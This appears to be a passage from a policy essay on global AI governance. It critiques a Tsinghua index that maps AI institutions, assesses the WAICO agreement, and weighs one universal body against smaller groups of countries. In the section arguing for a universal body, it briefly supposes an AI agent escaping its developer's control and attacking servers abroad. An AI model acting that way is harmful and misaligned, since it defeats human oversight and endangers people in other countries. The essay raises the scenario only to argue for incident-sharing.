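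The case for wider participation still holds after these corrections, because the regional pattern in the Advisory Body's count is too strong to be an accident of the sample. In domestic policymaking, developing countries' share of new AI policy instruments rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024, according to the Igarapé Institute. More of these governments now have their own policies to defend in an international negotiation.

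### A map of the institutions

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the aims of these institutions as well as their membership. In a draft from June 2026, a month before countries signed the WAICO agreement, they coded 15 instruments from public documents. For each, they scored the emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

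orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means more emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative score more on rights and safety. The researchers also rated how open each body's membership is, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open to all). A separate formalisation score, from 0 to 5, gives a body one point each for having a published charter, rules for making decisions, a secretariat, a clear membership and its own budget.

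| Instrument | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
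| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude from these scores that WAICO would fill an empty position on their map, because no existing multilateral body was open to every country, applied no test of political values and centred its agenda on development. The only other instrument in that part of the map was China's 2023 initiative, a government statement that no country can join.

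UNESCO's recommendation is the difficulty. It has universal entry, the highest possible score for development and an orientation of +1.0. Whether WAICO's position was empty depends on how positive a score must be to count:

| Minimum orientation, with universal entry | Instruments that qualify |
|---|---|
| +2.0 | WAICO |
| +1.5 | WAICO and China's 2023 initiative |
| +1.0 | The same two and UNESCO's recommendation |
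| 0.0 | The same three and the UN's Dialogue and Panel |

The researchers describe UNESCO as near the centre of their map, but its score is closer to that of China's initiative than to zero. They do not explain why they draw the line between +1.0 and +1.5.

Correcting a flaw in the index strengthens the claim about an empty position. The index adds three scores and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full emphasis to all five principles would score +1 rather than zero. UNESCO's +1.0 may therefore mean that its recommendation emphasises all five. Averaging each side before subtracting puts a fully balanced text at zero. If UNESCO's recommendation has full marks for rights, which is likely, its corrected score would be between 0 and +0.17. WAICO's would be between +0.50 and +0.67, which leaves a clear gap between them on this fairer scale.

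The claim is still about emphasis rather than what countries can get. The researchers left the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, out of their sample, although it has nearly universal membership and has long done development work. They argue that ITU is a technical agency and would sit near the centre, but they did not score it. They also acknowledge that no second group has checked their coding. Developing countries that wanted an open forum on AI and development already had UNESCO and ITU, so WAICO's real novelty was that it was devoted solely to AI and had Chinese funding.

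Guey and colleagues predicted that mostly developing countries would join WAICO, that entry would carry no political condition, and that membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI. Judging by the July signatures, all three predictions have held so far. Of the partnership's members, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed the WAICO agreement. These were fairly safe predictions, since China had already announced that WAICO would be open to all and aimed at poorer countries. Georgia is a less expected case, because it has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Small states seem to see less need to choose a side than the overall pattern of memberships suggests.

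WAICO's formalisation score of 1 needs revision. The agreement that countries signed in July provides a charter, a secretariat, decision-making rules and a defined membership, which would earn four points out of five. Public accounts of the agreement do not explain the budget, so WAICO cannot yet be given the fifth point. WAICO has not started work, but the researchers also gave four points to the Council of Europe's convention, which is not in force, and described every initiative except WAICO as operating. By the same standard, WAICO now matches the OECD principles and the Global Partnership on formalisation, though it has done far less than either.

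### One universal body or several smaller ones

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether the world should govern AI through one central body or many. They found that a fragmented system has drawbacks, but also that its competing forums can experiment and adapt. They also described a trade-off in which agreements that demand more of their members attract fewer governments.

The UN has the advantage in legitimacy, because a rule that applies to a hospital in Senegal is easier to defend if Senegal had a say in it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also saw practical problems with having many rule-makers. The number of AI standards from the main international standards bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, without agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". As a result, the same product could meet one body's safety standard and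 fail another's.

The UN's legitimacy has limits too. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The people AI affects are therefore not represented equally.

Small groups are usually faster, but the legal form of an agreement matters at least as much as the number of governments:

| Result | Participants | Time taken |
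|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | 5 months |
| Safety network, from agreement in Seoul to first meeting | 10 members | 6 months |
| UNESCO's recommendation | 193 members | 2 years |
| Council of Europe convention | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | Over 4 years, not yet in force |

UNESCO agreed a universal text in only two years because the text was voluntary. The Council of Europe worked with far fewer governments, most of them with similar legal traditions, and still has no treaty in force. A binding UN convention on frontier AI would involve a membership as large as UNESCO's and the slower process of making a binding treaty, so it would probably take longer than either.

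Safety work has gone deepest in small groups. According to the ITU, the American and British AI safety institutes formed a partnership on joint testing in 2024 that others have since copied. Late that year they published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No UN body has done anything comparable. Developers will show an unreleased model to a few trusted specialists with security clearances, but they are unlikely to show it to representatives of 193 governments. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect countries with shared security interests to cooperate most deeply, for similar reasons.

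Kerry and colleagues make a broader argument for having many bodies, which they compare to the internet. They point out that the internet has no central authority, yet technical organisations have kept it working for decades with limited government involvement. In their view, if one route fails, information can take another, and if several groups try different approaches, governments can copy what works.

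The value of that redundancy depends on how independent the groups are. Suppose each of three institutes has a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If all three use the same tests, the chance stays at 60 per cent.

The initiatives are less independent of one another than they appear, because the United States belongs to or has signed up to six of the seven in the table, all but the BRICS statement. When an election led its government to lose interest in AI safety in 2025, the G7's statements and the name of the safety network changed within a year. The comparison with the internet is also imperfect, because a network that refuses the common technical rules loses its connection, while a developer that ignores a safety standard may gain an advantage.

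Deadlock is the greatest danger for a universal body. If each government independently has a 1 per cent chance of blocking an agreement, ten governments will reach consensus about 90 per cent of the time, but 193 governments will do so only about 14 per cent of the time. Majority voting avoids this but cannot bind the governments that lose. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for the United States and China at present. American leaders see no reason to let a treaty constrain their industry when they could regulate it themselves, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training.

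Small groups do not solve that problem either, because they avoid the central dispute by leaving one side out. The safety network can agree more easily without China, as can BRICS without the United States. But a test method perfected by eight allies is of limited use if laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou never adopt it.

The best argument for one universal body is that smaller clubs of countries cannot contain some dangers. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control may attack a server in any country, and a country that belongs to no club may be the last to hear of it. A single body could keep a shared list of emergency contacts, severity scale and record of incidents. It could also bring distrustful governments together before a crisis forces them to talk. Regional clubs would be more likely to develop incompatible rules, which would let developers choose the weakest.

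The strongest argument for having several bodies is that AI will change faster than any universal organisation can agree on difficult issues. A few capable governments can test a new model this month, learn from their mistakes and bring in others later. If one forum stalls, as the G7 has on safety, another can continue. With a single body, governments that wanted delay would only need to obstruct one forum, and a failure there would affect everyone.

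On the evidence so far, the choice between a universal body and small groups should depend on the task. Incident warnings help only the countries that receive them and reveal few secrets, so a universal body should handle them. Testing unreleased models requires rare skills and trust, so small groups should lead it, preferably more than one, using different methods. Participants in the Brookings meeting largely agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes, and these would help with the testing.

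The safety institutes and the UN's Scientific Panel also need a connection, since none exists now. The institutes could train testers from countries outside their network and give the Panel their findings, with dangerous details removed. The Panel would then have better evidence than the documents companies publish, and countries such as Ghana would learn about a dangerous model without having to join the network. The institutes' governments would have to spend some time and give up a little control over information. They would not have to accept UN authority over their laboratories, which is the demand most likely to make the larger plan fail.
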